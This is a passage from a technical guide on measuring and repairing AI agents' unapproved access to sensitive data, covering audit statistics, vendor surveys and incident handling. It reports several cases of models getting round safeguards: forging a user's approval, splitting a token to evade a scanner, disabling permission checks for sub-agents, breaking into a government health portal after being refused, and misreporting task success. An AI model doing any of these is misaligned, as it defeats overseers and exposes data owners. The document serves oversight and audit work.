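In *Audit-based Compliance Control (AC2) for EHR Systems*, Dekker, den Hartog and Etalle argue for moving most checks to a later audit. They say that no access rules can cover every circumstance in a hospital, and that the more protection a hospital adds, the more likely it is that someone entitled to a record won't get it in time. In their design, the system confirms users' identities and checks only basic permissions before granting access. Staff can authorise their own exceptions and justify them later.

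The later check is stricter than a search for plausible reasons. If a privacy officer asks Dr David why he read Alice's medical data, Dr David has to supply a formal proof that he was allowed to. He can base it on the hospital's policy that doctors may read their own patients' records and his log entry from the day Alice became his patient. A program helps him find the proof, and a second, much simpler program checks it.

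When permission has been passed on, the auditor has to trace it back to its source. Alice might have let Dr David share her file with other doctors. If a second doctor reads it and cites Dr David's permission, the auditor can ask Dr David to prove he had the right to give it, and he can produce Alice's consent. In the payroll case, the sub-agent could justify its read of South's salaries with the head of payroll's decision. Nobody could justify the read of the exit interviews this way, because the manager's ticket contains no permission from the interviews' owner.

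A later audit can't take back data that has already been disclosed. Dekker and colleagues say their approach keeps control over data after access, but this control consists of holding people to account. An audit might get someone dismissed for selling a patient's diagnosis, but the buyer would still have the diagnosis.

Which approach does less harm depends on how often requests are improper and what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the share of requests that are improper, *H* the harm from one improper disclosure, and *D* the average cost of making a proper request wait for a check. If the check stops every improper request and a later audit stops none, checking first is better when

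*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

As an invented example, suppose that 1 request in 1,000 on a hospital ward is improper and causes £5,000 of harm, while waiting for approval costs £50 on average because a few delays injure patients. Checking first would prevent £5 of harm per request and cost about £50. For payroll, suppose that 1 request in 100 is improper and causes £20,000 of harm, while a delay costs £10 of an analyst's time. Checking first would then prevent £200 of harm per request and cost about £10. Fear of an audit also stops some staff from making improper requests, which favours checking their access afterwards, but this doesn't apply to agents.

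A later audit also protects people only if someone carries it out. The trust in Hystad's study recorded about 550 exceptions a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take 27.5 hours a day, and the trust's system managers complained of poor support for analysing the logs. Riksrevisjonen, Norway's national audit office, examined four hospital trusts and found that staff could access more health information than their work required, and that the trusts did not systematically control or follow up that access. At two of the four, staff had lent each other their usernames and passwords, so even a careful auditor could have questioned the wrong person.

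For agents that read sensitive company data, checking before access is better on balance, because an agent can usually wait for an answer without anyone being harmed. Emergencies are the exception, and they have a separate process.

Some conditions can only be checked after access is granted. Dekker and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets someone act on condition that they notify a particular doctor within two days. Payroll could similarly approve a read on Monday on condition that the agent deletes its extract by Wednesday. The access check has to allow or refuse the read on Monday, before anyone can know whether the agent will delete the extract.

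## Measuring how many accesses lack approval

The daily match gives every access an outcome, so a company can count a month of outcomes and report the percentage of accesses that had no approval. If the head of payroll heard that the figure was 4.5%, they would naturally ask which accesses the total includes and how wrong the figure could be.

### Four measures

Let *N* be the number of times agents accessed sensitive resources in a month. Let *U* be the number of those accesses that lacked a valid approval, and *M* the number of those unapproved accesses in which the agent had no way to request approval. Let *R* be the number of sensitive resources, and *R*ₚ the number of those with a working path for requesting approval.

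| Measure | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved rate | *U* / *N* | Judging how often agents access sensitive data without approval |
| Missing-path share | *M* / *U* | Judging how much of the problem new paths could fix |
| Path coverage | *R*ₚ / *R* | Finding resources where agents have nobody to ask |
| Time to detection | Time found − time of access | Judging how long an unapproved access goes unnoticed |

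Auditors won't be able to classify every access. If they find that *U* of *N* accesses were unapproved and can't classify another *X*, the unapproved rate lies between *U*/*N* and (*U* + *X*)/*N*. The company should report both ends, because if it reported only the lower one, losing records of unapproved accesses would lower the reported rate.

Path coverage is easy to overstate, because an agent can't use a request form that requires a human login. The company should count a resource as covered only if every kind of agent that can reach it has a recently tested way to request approval.

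Time to detection can be measured only for accesses that someone has found, so a company that searches only yesterday's logs will have a very short average. A safer method is to take all the unapproved accesses known to have happened in a given month, such as March, and report what share the company found within a day, a week and a month. If the company finds another March access in August, the figures for March will get worse, which correctly reflects the late detection.

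### Accesses, runs, agents or resources

Suppose a company's 40 agents carry out 8,000 task runs in a month and make 200,000 accesses to 200 sensitive resources. Of those accesses, 9,000 have no approval. One faulty job made 6,000 of them in three runs, and the other 3,000 are spread over 597 runs.

| Counted by | With at least one unapproved access | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 9,000 | 200,000 | 4.5% |
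| Task run | 600 | 8,000 | 7.5% |
| Agent | 28 | 40 | 70% |
| Resource | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| Company | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All five percentages are correct. If an engineer fixes the faulty job, the rate per access falls to about 1.5%, while the rate per run stays at 7.5%. A company should report both rates. If it reported only the rate per access, it would claim to have removed two-thirds of the problem, although almost as many tasks would still go wrong as before.

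Neither rate reflects how much data an access exposed, so for personal data the company also needs the number of people affected.

### One month, worked through

The 9,000 in that example is an estimate. The company's query returned 12,000 accesses that matched no approval, or 6% of the 200,000 in the logs. Some of these had a valid approval that the query missed, for instance because a record arrived late or a table had an unfamiliar name.

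An auditor draws 400 of the 12,000 at random and investigates each by hand. Suppose all 400 can be settled, and 100 turn out to be matching errors. The other 75% really had no approval, which suggests a total of about 9,000. With *p* for the share found and *n* for the sample size, the usual 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.75 ± 0.042

That gives between about 8,500 and 9,500 unapproved accesses, or roughly 4.2% to 4.8% of the total.

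This formula holds only if the auditor draws accesses one by one. Accesses in the same task run tend to share the same fault, so checking 20 accesses in each of 20 runs tends to give less information than checking 400 drawn individually, although the reviewer then has to understand only 20 tasks. In the worst case, where each run is either all errors or all genuine, the 400 accesses from 20 runs carry no more information than 20 would, and the interval would widen to about 3.4% to 5.6%.

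The same sample can be used to estimate the missing-path share. Of the 12,000 unmatched accesses, 3,000 (25%) were on resources with no path, but the missing-path share is probably higher because matching errors are probably rarer on those resources, where nobody could have requested an approval for the matching to miss. Suppose 100 of the 400 sampled accesses were on such resources and 10 of them were errors, compared with 90 of the other 300. Then an estimated 90% of the 3,000 accesses, or 2,700, were unapproved, as were 70% of the other 9,000, or 6,300. The missing-path share is 2,700 of the 9,000 unapproved accesses, or 30%, with an interval of about 25% to 35%.

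If 12 of the 200 resources have no path, path coverage is 94%. A manager who saw only that figure might not realize that those 12 resources account for almost a third of the unapproved accesses.

#### False matches

The query also found approvals for 188,000 accesses, but some of those matches may be wrong. The auditor checks a random 300 of them and finds no false matches. If 1% of all the matches were false, a sample of 300 would still contain no false matches about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. So up to about 1% of the matches could plausibly be false, which would add up to about 1,880 unapproved accesses and raise the rate from 4.5% to as much as 5.4%.

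The possible extra 1,880 accesses are a larger uncertainty than the first sample's margin of about 500 either way, so the auditor should use any spare time to check more matches. A sample of 1,500 matches with no errors would reduce the possible extra to about 376.

A reviewer has to trace each sampled match between an access and an approval back to the person or rule that gave the approval. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a check that required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. Fable 5.1 passed the check by quoting words the user had never written. If a log stored that quotation as the approval, the operation would match an approval, and the reviewer would find the fault only by looking for the user's own message.

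#### Accesses that nobody logged

Now suppose a tenth of all accesses never reached the logs. The 200,000 logged accesses are then 90% of about 222,000. If *s* is the unlogged share and *r* the rate among logged accesses, the true rate lies between

(1 − *s*) × *r* and (1 − *s*) × *r* + *s*

The lower end is the rate if every unlogged access had approval, and the upper end is the rate if none did. With *s* at 10% and *r* at 4.5%, the range is about 4% to 14%. Including sampling error and possible false matches widens the range to 3.8% to 15.1%.

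Better logging narrows this range far more than extra reviewing does. Checking 4,000 unmatched accesses instead of 400, at ten minutes each, would take another 600 hours and remove less than half a percentage point of uncertainty. Cutting the share of accesses that go unlogged from 10% to 1% would shrink the range from ten percentage points to one.

To estimate *s*, the company can compare two independent records of the same accesses. On the day when the access check allowed 412 payroll reads, the database recorded 430. Of these, 409 appeared in both records, so together they held 433 different reads. If each record misses reads independently of the other, the estimated total is 412 × 430 / 409, which is also about 433, so almost no reads were missing from both. But the independence assumption fails when an agent reads last Friday's extract from a shared drive, because that read involves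 neither the access check nor the database.

The company also can't assume that the missing accesses resemble the logged ones. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting on Anthropic's human feedback platforms switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged conversations. It affected around 133 million exchanges up to April 2026. A count of flagged conversations based on those records would have been zero, whatever the contractors had typed.

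#### Sampling some traffic more heavily

A company may not be able to match every access automatically, and it will usually want to check payroll more closely than source code. It then has to weight the results. If a reviewer checks one access in ten, each unapproved access found stands for ten. For groups *h* with *u*ₕ unapproved accesses found and a sampling rate of *f*ₕ, the estimated total is

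*U* ≈ Σ *u*ₕ / *f*ₕ

| Group | Accesses | Sampling rate | Checked | Unapproved found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 20,000 | 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Everything else | 180,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,800 | 70 | 7,000 |
| Both | 200,000 | | 3,800 | 270 | 9,000 |

Dividing 270 by 3,800 gives 7.1%, which is too high because payroll makes up over half the sample but only a tenth of the traffic. The weighted estimate is 4.5%, with an interval of about 3.7% to 5.3%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the second group, where each finding represents a hundred accesses. The company needs to record the sampling rate with every reviewed access, because rates change and nobody can reconstruct the weights later without it.

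### What the vendor surveys count

Companies that sell access-control software have published much higher figures than 4.5%, but they count something else.

Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports an online survey of 1,000 employees at US firms with at least 250 staff. Half worked in IT or security and half in software development. The survey found that agents access unapproved data at 41% of organisations. This is presumably the share of respondents who said so about their own employer, and it doesn't measure how often such access happens. Respondents could report only what they had noticed or heard about. A third of those in IT and security had no idea how many agents and other non-human accounts their company was using, and Atwell concedes that nobody can offer more than a best guess about what agents access.

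Atwell also writes that agents access roughly twice as much as they are approved to. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* repeats this as twice as much data, which sounds like a measure of volume. The chart behind the claim compares the types of data agents are allowed to access with the types they can access in practice. The claim appears to mean that, for a category such as HR data, about twice as many respondents said agents could reach it as said agents were allowed to. "Can reach" also describes what an agent's permissions let it read, not what it has read.

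Delinea (2026) surveyed 2,254 IT and security leaders in eight countries, at organisations with at least 500 employees that use AI. In results published on 29 September, 87% said an AI tool or agent had accessed sensitive data beyond its intended scope in the past year. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l'IA l'accès aux données sensibles ?*, a French news report, says about three-quarters of that 87% had confirmed it. That would mean around 65% of everyone surveyed had confirmed it and another 22% only suspected it.

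Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* describes the same question as covering access beyond what the task required. An access can exceed what a task required and still have a valid approval, if the owner adopted a generous rule. The pay agent's read of the exit interviews was exactly what its task required, yet it had no approval.

The headline figure in a third vendor survey depends heavily on which incidents are counted. Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope, including 36% that caught a near-miss before it did any damage. Counting only organisations that reported a measurable effect on the business would lower the figure to 29%.

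The 41% in July and the 87% in September come from surveys that asked different people in different countries, and Delinea's covered larger firms and a full year, so the figures don't show that the problem doubled over the summer. The sellers also benefit from alarming results. That doesn't make the answers false, and it's quite believable that most large organisations have had at least one such access. But we can't tell from a survey of this kind whether a firm had one or a million.

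Delinea reports that 55% of organisations took a full day or longer to catch an agent outside its scope. According to Help Net Security, the question was about the most recent instance. The figure has a similar limit, since it excludes instances that nobody has caught. The true delays are probably longer.

### What Anthropic's figures count

Anthropic's figures come from records of what its models did, so they are better evidence than recollection. Automated monitoring of internal use found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model responses). One kind of circumvention, writing scripts to start other agents with their permission checks off, occurred in fewer than 0.001%. Anthropic gave the same 0.01% upper limit for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, whose rarer offences included trying to access a service illegitimately.

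A completion is a very small unit. If a task takes 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean that the model circumvents a restriction in up to 2% of tasks. The surveys use a very large unit, which is the main reason their percentages are so much higher. If each completion has a chance *p* of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* goes wrong is

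1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 0.01%, this reaches 87% after about 20,400 completions. An organisation whose agents produced only 56 completions a day would reach that number within a year. So Delinea's 87% and Anthropic's 0.01% could both be right even if they measured the same behaviour.

An audit of completed accesses and Anthropic's monitor measure different behaviour. When the pay agent read 4,200 rows through the analyst's old permission, it didn't circumvent anything, so there would have been nothing for Anthropic's monitor to flag. The system card also includes several attempts that another safeguard blocked, which an audit of completed accesses would leave out.

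The rate also depends on how much the monitor catches. Anthropic later tested part of this monitoring on three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the systems as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But in another incident, the monitor flagged the model only because its reasoning described the harm, so removing the reasoning would have let the actions pass.

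If *F* is the number of flagged cases, the number of real ones is roughly

*F* × precision / recall

where precision is the share of flags that are correct and recall is the share of real cases that get flagged. In the invented month, the sample of unmatched accesses measured precision, at 75%. The sample of matched accesses put a lower limit on recall, at 9,000 out of 10,880, or 83%. A published rate that gives neither could be too high or too low.

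#### Five rates for one model

Anthropic has tested the model behind Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in several other ways. The system card describes computer tasks that began at a login screen with no credentials supplied. The later assessment used a simulated hacking exercise and a set of simulated coding tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports another test, which ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. In most of them, the model could solve the task only by escaping the sandbox.

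| What Anthropic counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Login tasks in which the model guessed or otherwise sought credentials | 100% |
| Simulated hacking exercises with at least one severely harmful action | 33% |
| Weakened-sandbox scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside | 21% |
| Simulated coding tasks in which it tried to leave its sandbox | 0% |
| Monitored completions in which it circumvented a restriction | Under 0.01% |

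The first four rates describe what the model does when researchers give it an obstacle or a temptation. In the hacking exercise, an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic says it doesn't know how often such conditions arise in real use. Without that number, nobody can convert a test result into a rate for ordinary work. The tests are still useful for comparing models under the same conditions. For example, Mythos 5 went outside the weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and the newest version, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%.

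#### The transcript reviews

Anthropic's searches of old transcripts come closest to the audit described here, because their purpose was to find unauthorised access in completed work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, one of which consisted of four separate runs against the same company. The rate is therefore 1 in 47,000 counting incidents, or 1 in 23,500 counting runs.

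The fourth incident, which the first search had missed, brought the total to seven runs among the 481 million transcripts of the wider search, or about 1 in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000 between the two searches, although the number of bad runs went up. The first search covered only cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The second added training environments, subagents' logs and many tests unrelated to hacking, where a break-in was much less likely.

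The first stage of the wider search looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed only 1.9% of the transcripts to Claude for review. This filtering makes a very large search practical, but Claude never reviews an incident that the first stage misses. The scan found all four known incidents again, but a scan that missed half of all incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four.

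Random sampling is a poor way to check what such a scan dropped. If reviewers read 3,000 of the 472 million rejected transcripts and found nothing, as many as 472,000 of them (0.1%) could still contain a break-in. Planting cases works better, as it does for testing the logs. If a company's search finds all 300 planted unapproved reads, it probably misses fewer than 1% of accesses like those, though it may still miss kinds that nobody thought to plant.

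The reviews also give real detection times. Anthropic began the first search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for three months because nobody was looking. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything either. The fourth incident, from January, came to light in August, about seven months later. Finding it raised the average time to detection, even though Anthropic's searching had improved.

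### Missing paths in the published figures

None of these figures is a missing-path share. Calculating one requires a list of unapproved accesses and a record of whether the agent could have asked for approval of each one at the time. The surveys don't list accesses, and Anthropic's published rates don't separate cases where the model had someone to ask from cases where it didn't.

The surveys hint at both missing and skipped approval paths. In 1Password's survey, 21% of respondents said their company had no formal approach to managing agents' access, and only 33% of developers said they had a secure way to use agents, although 65% were expected or encouraged to use them. Such companies are likely to have missing paths. In Delinea's second survey, of 2,250 employees outside IT, 76% admitted bypassing the required approval process for using AI at some point, which suggests skipped paths. These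 figures describe people, so they can't be used to calculate the share of accesses that lack approval.

Anthropic's login tasks seem to offer something firmer, since every production Claude model tried to obtain credentials every time. However, this is the chance of a workaround when the model lacks what it needs, whereas the missing-path share is the chance that a path was missing when an access turns out to be unapproved. Let *a* be the share of tasks with no path, *w* the chance that an agent goes ahead anyway on those tasks, and *k* the chance that it skips a path that does exist. If each such task produces one unapproved access,

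missing-path share = *aw* / (*aw* + (1 − *a*)*k*)

If *w* is 100%, as in the login tasks, and 1% of tasks have no path, the missing-path share is about 50% when agents skip existing paths 1% of the time, and about 17% when they skip them 5% of the time. An organisation would therefore need *a* and *k* from its own logs to tell whether building paths or enforcing existing ones would help more.

### When the rate becomes a target

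Suppose the company's board asks for an unapproved rate of no more than 2% by spring. The current rate is 4.5%, or 9,000 unapproved accesses out of 200,000. Managers could reach the target, or get a good part of the way there, without improving anything.

| Change | New rate | Effect on what agents read |
|---|---|---|
| A rule lets agents use payroll data "for business purposes", which covers 5,000 of the 9,000 | 2.0% | None |
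| Owners declare some resources no longer sensitive, removing 10,000 accesses, 6,000 of them unapproved | 1.6% | None |
| A scheduled job reads regional averages 100,000 more times under an existing rule | 3.0% | More reads of harmless data |
| The faulty job's 6,000 reads stop reaching the log | 1.5% | None |

Ordinary controls can catch most of these. Changes to the inventory leave a record, test reads reveal a broken log, and a sudden jump in *N* is easy to spot. The blanket rule is harder to catch because a good rule also lowers the rate. If the head of payroll sees that the nightly job often overruns and allows it another half an hour, the rate rightly falls.

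To tell the two apart, the auditor can check each month's accesses against both last quarter's rules and the current ones. If 4.5% lack approval under the old rules and 2% under the new ones, then 5,000 accesses became approved only because the rules changed, and each owner should be able to explain why. The auditor can also write 20 example accesses that payroll's owner agrees should not be approved, such as reading bank details for a pay study, and test them against the new rule. If the rule allows 18 of them, it is effectively a blanket approval.

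The other measures can mislead too. A manager can halve the missing-path share by publishing request forms that nobody answers, because accesses that had no approval path are then counted as having skipped one. Reporting how long agents wait for a decision would expose this. Having a formal policy is no longer an informative measure, since 99.7% of organisations in Delinea's survey have one on what data AI tools may access, while only about half check access against it in real time. A board that wants a target would do better to choose one that can't be met with paperwork, such as the share of planted unapproved reads that the access check blocks.

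## Repairing missing approval paths

Suppose the daily match finds that a search agent has opened 310 scanned passports, which the company once collected for business trips, and is still opening more. No approval covers the folder, and an agent has no way to ask for one. The company can decide next week whether agents should ever read passports. Until then, the work goes in this order:

1. Stop the access.
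2. Preserve the logs and the agent's saved run.
3. Find out what the agent read and where the data went.
4. Notify the people who need to know.
5. Repair the gap.

To stop the access, an engineer has to pause the agent and also withdraw its permission, close its open sessions, and hold its queued jobs and sub-agents. If the agent read a password or token, the engineer should replace it, because copies may remain elsewhere. The engineer shouldn't delete the agent's virtual machine, because it may hold the only record of what the agent did with local files.

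Auditors should copy records that will soon expire to a place that neither the agent nor the team running it can change. BigQuery, for example, keeps job history for 180 days, so an auditor has ten days left to copy the record of an access that is 170 days old.

The auditor traces the data by following the run identifier through the file store, the mail service and every other system the agent used. Suppose the agent copied all 310 scans into its search index and showed 12 of them to employees, one of whom e-mailed a scan to a travel agency. The company has to deal with the index, the employees' chats, the agency and the AI provider, and deleting the original folder would not solve the problem in any of these places. The agent's own report can't replace this tracing. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of NormCyber warns that an agent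 that has bypassed a control will sometimes report that the task went fine.

The owner of the data should hear the same day, even if the tracing has barely started.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a health statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics, and wrote files there. OpenAI found no evidence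 that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on e-mails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
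| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the e-mail | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces the breach | 97 |

OpenAI therefore sent a notice 29 days after documenting the incident, or 30 days after detecting the problem if it did so on 11 August, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports. It sent the notice to an address for public tip-offs, where it remained unread for almost 36 hours until the daily check.

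Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before giving notice. Kwon now thinks it is better to give notice with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The notice was still inaccurate after a month's delay. The e-mail reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's later statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A first notice can be short as long as it separates what the company knows from what it is still checking and gives a date for the next update. The sender should also confirm that somebody has read it.

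Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the e-mail. The organisation running an agent may be the only one that knows what the agent did, so it can't count on the data's owner to notice. In a later case, OpenAI told the New South Wales government within 48 hours, which Kwon attributed to monitoring models in real time during tests.

An approval path inside OpenAI would not have made this access legitimate, because the data belonged to someone else. The portal had also refused the agent several times, according to the prime minister's account in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). The model should have answered that it couldn't find the figure in published statistics. Developers can make that answer more likely by rewarding it in training.

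### Which reporting duties apply

Besides telling the owner, a company may be legally required to tell a regulator or the people affected. The triggers for this requirement differ considerably, as three laws show.

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The organisation responsible for the personal data | A security breach that leads to unauthorised access, disclosure or loss, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
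| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |

Under the GDPR, if a breach poses a high risk to people, the organisation must also tell them without undue delay. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline for notifying regulators to 96 hours and requiring that notice only for high-risk breaches, so a company should check which text is in force.

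SB 53 (text on Counsel Stack) cuts the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same exception.

Both American laws set a high threshold. The bill text from the New York State Senate lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

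- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

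The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the first three as triggers in California too. Under these definitions, even the Medicare break-in would probably not have required a report, because it injured nobody and the model bypassed Services Australia's controls rather than deceiving OpenAI. Neither law requires reports from companies that use agents but don't train frontier models.

Australia may set a lower threshold. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation the government accepted was only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

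For most companies, the GDPR is the law to check first, because unauthorised access by the company's own staff or software can be a breach under it. The company may well have to report the passport scan that went to a travel agency. The pay agent's second read of North's salaries was for the same analyst and involved no new recipient, so the risk to employees was probably too low to require a report. The company must still document any breach it decides not to report. An unapproved read of source code that contains no personal data triggers none of the three laws, though a customer contract might require notice.

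### Choosing the repair

Once the urgent work is done, the company has four options for each gap. The choice depends on whether and how often the agent needs the data, how sensitive the data is, and whether an owner can make the decision.

| Repair | Need | Frequency | Sensitivity | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove this agent's access | None for this agent | Any | Any | Confirms that the agent can do without it |
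| Create a path for requests | Real, but different each time | Occasional | Medium or high | Can answer in time, or has a deputy who can |
| Write a standing rule | Real, and the same each time | Frequent | Low, or low once the rule limits what the agent sees | Takes responsibility for the rule |
| Leave the resource closed to all agents | None, or a safer source meets it | Any | Very high or unknown | Refuses access, or doesn't exist yet |

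Reviewers should consider whether an agent needs the data before how often it reads it, because a faulty job can read a table 6,000 times without needing it. The agent's user can explain the task, and the data owner can judge whether less data would be enough.

The folder of passport scans had no owner, so the company closes it to all agents on the first day. The person who maintains the inventory finds that the travel manager is responsible for the scans. The employees who saw them had only asked when their passports would expire, so the travel manager keeps the folder closed, deletes the scans of people who have left, and gives the search agent a way to tell each employee their own expiry date. The path table now lists a refusal and a contact for the folder, and future agents have a safer source for expiry dates.

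An agent that plans shifts reads the absence table 1,900 times a month to see who is away, but the table also gives medical reasons. The head of HR operations owns the table and would give the same answer every time. At three minutes each, individual decisions would take 95 hours a month. The owner instead writes a standing rule that lets this agent read names and dates through a restricted view, and the database team removes the agent's access to the full table.

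Three agents read the **exit interviews** 14 times in a month, for questions ranging from pay to complaints about one manager. The interviews are sensitive and approval depends on the purpose, so the HR director opens a request path. At ten minutes each, 14 decisions take a little over two hours a month. A rule would save that time, but it would have to cover both a general study of why people leave and a search for who complained about their manager.

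When it's less obvious whether to use a path or a rule, the owner can decide 20 past cases one at a time. If the owner approves 13 and refuses 7, one rule for all of them would be too broad, although a narrower rule might cover the 13. If the owner approves all 20 for the same reason, a rule is reasonable for modestly sensitive data. But the owner might still refuse up to 14% of similar cases, so more sensitive data needs a larger sample.

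### Why past accesses should not become policy automatically

Software can draft access rules from the permissions an account has used, which helps remove excess access. If the pay agent can read 40 tables but has used only 6 in three months, the draft removes its access to the other 34.

But suppose two of the six it keeps are the full payroll table, including bank details, and an old copy that the agent found after being refused access. A rule written from the log would allow both permanently, so the next audit would find them covered. An attacker who got the agent to read a table could make that access permanent in the same way. The draft can also omit something the agent needs but hasn't used lately, such as a table for the year-end accounts.

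The log is better used to help the owner check, for each table in the draft, which accesses had approval, what task they served and whether a narrower view would have been enough. The software can remove unused permissions after checking with the owner, but it should not add permissions until someone has approved them.

### Approving an access after it happened

Owners will also want to correct the approval records for past accesses, and sometimes that is fair. Suppose the head of payroll approves a read at 09:00, the agent makes it at 10:15, and the approval system then loses the morning's records. If the mail server still has the system's 09:00 notice with the full terms, the auditor can restore the approval and count the read as covered, because the decision and its record both existed before the access. If the only evidence is the head of payroll's memory of saying yes, the outcome should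 stay "cannot be determined".

In other cases, nobody decided on the access beforehand, but the owner reviews it later and has no objection. The owner can then accept it, which may settle whether anyone needs to take further action. The access is still unapproved, and accepting it afterwards doesn't remove the company's duty to report a breach.

Approving an access afterwards hides a breach if the approval replaces the original outcome. Besides backdating, a reviewer should look for an approval whose scope exactly matches what the agent read, or for one person who approved thousands of accesses in an afternoon. Someone other than the person whose agent made the access should decide whether it was acceptable, and they need to know where the data went.

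The log entry for the review should name the reviewer and give the verdict and the evidence. If owners accept 5,400 of the month's 9,000 unapproved accesses, the company should still report a rate of 4.5% and add that owners later accepted 60% of those accesses. Reporting only the remaining 3,600 would give 1.8%, even though agents made all 9,000 without approval. Restored records do lower the rate, so the company should also publish how many records it restored.

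### Replaying past cases

A repair that looks right in the path table can still fail in use. The quickest test is to rerun old queries through the new access check, using decoy data and the permits in force when the queries were first run. In the invented log for 30 November, the five accesses without valid approval should now fail, and the six with valid approval should still pass. The message refusing access to exit interviews should name the new request form.

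This tests the check but not how an agent reacts to it. To test the reaction, the company has to run the agent again in the same situation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes such a test on a model built to work alone for long periods. During limited use inside OpenAI, the model had got round several restrictions. In one case, a scanner detected an access token and blocked the model, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when it ran the program.

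OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

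The account gives no counts, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out a catch rate. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other machines and tried to enter some colleagues' machines, all without a good reason. The severity judgement depends on what those machines held. If they had held patient files, an auditor would have wanted the monitor to catch this.

OpenAI also notes that a replayed model won't always attempt the same action again. A company should therefore calculate the success rate of new controls only from the runs in which the agent attempts the unapproved access. Suppose it replays 40 past cases ten times each, and the agent attempts the access in 100 of the 400 runs. If the new controls block 90 attempts, their success rate is 90%. Including all 400 runs would give 97.5%, but the controls had nothing to block in 300 of them. The company should also replay the cases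 under the old controls, in case the agent happened to behave better this time.

When the company tests a new approval path, the agent's behavior after a block matters as much as the block itself. If the agent files a request in 70 of the 90 blocked runs, stops in 12 and looks for another route in 8, the path works most of the time, but those 8 runs need investigation. The company should also replay legitimate tasks and have the real owner answer some of the requests to see how long approval takes, since a three-day wait is too long for an analyst whose report is due tomorrow.
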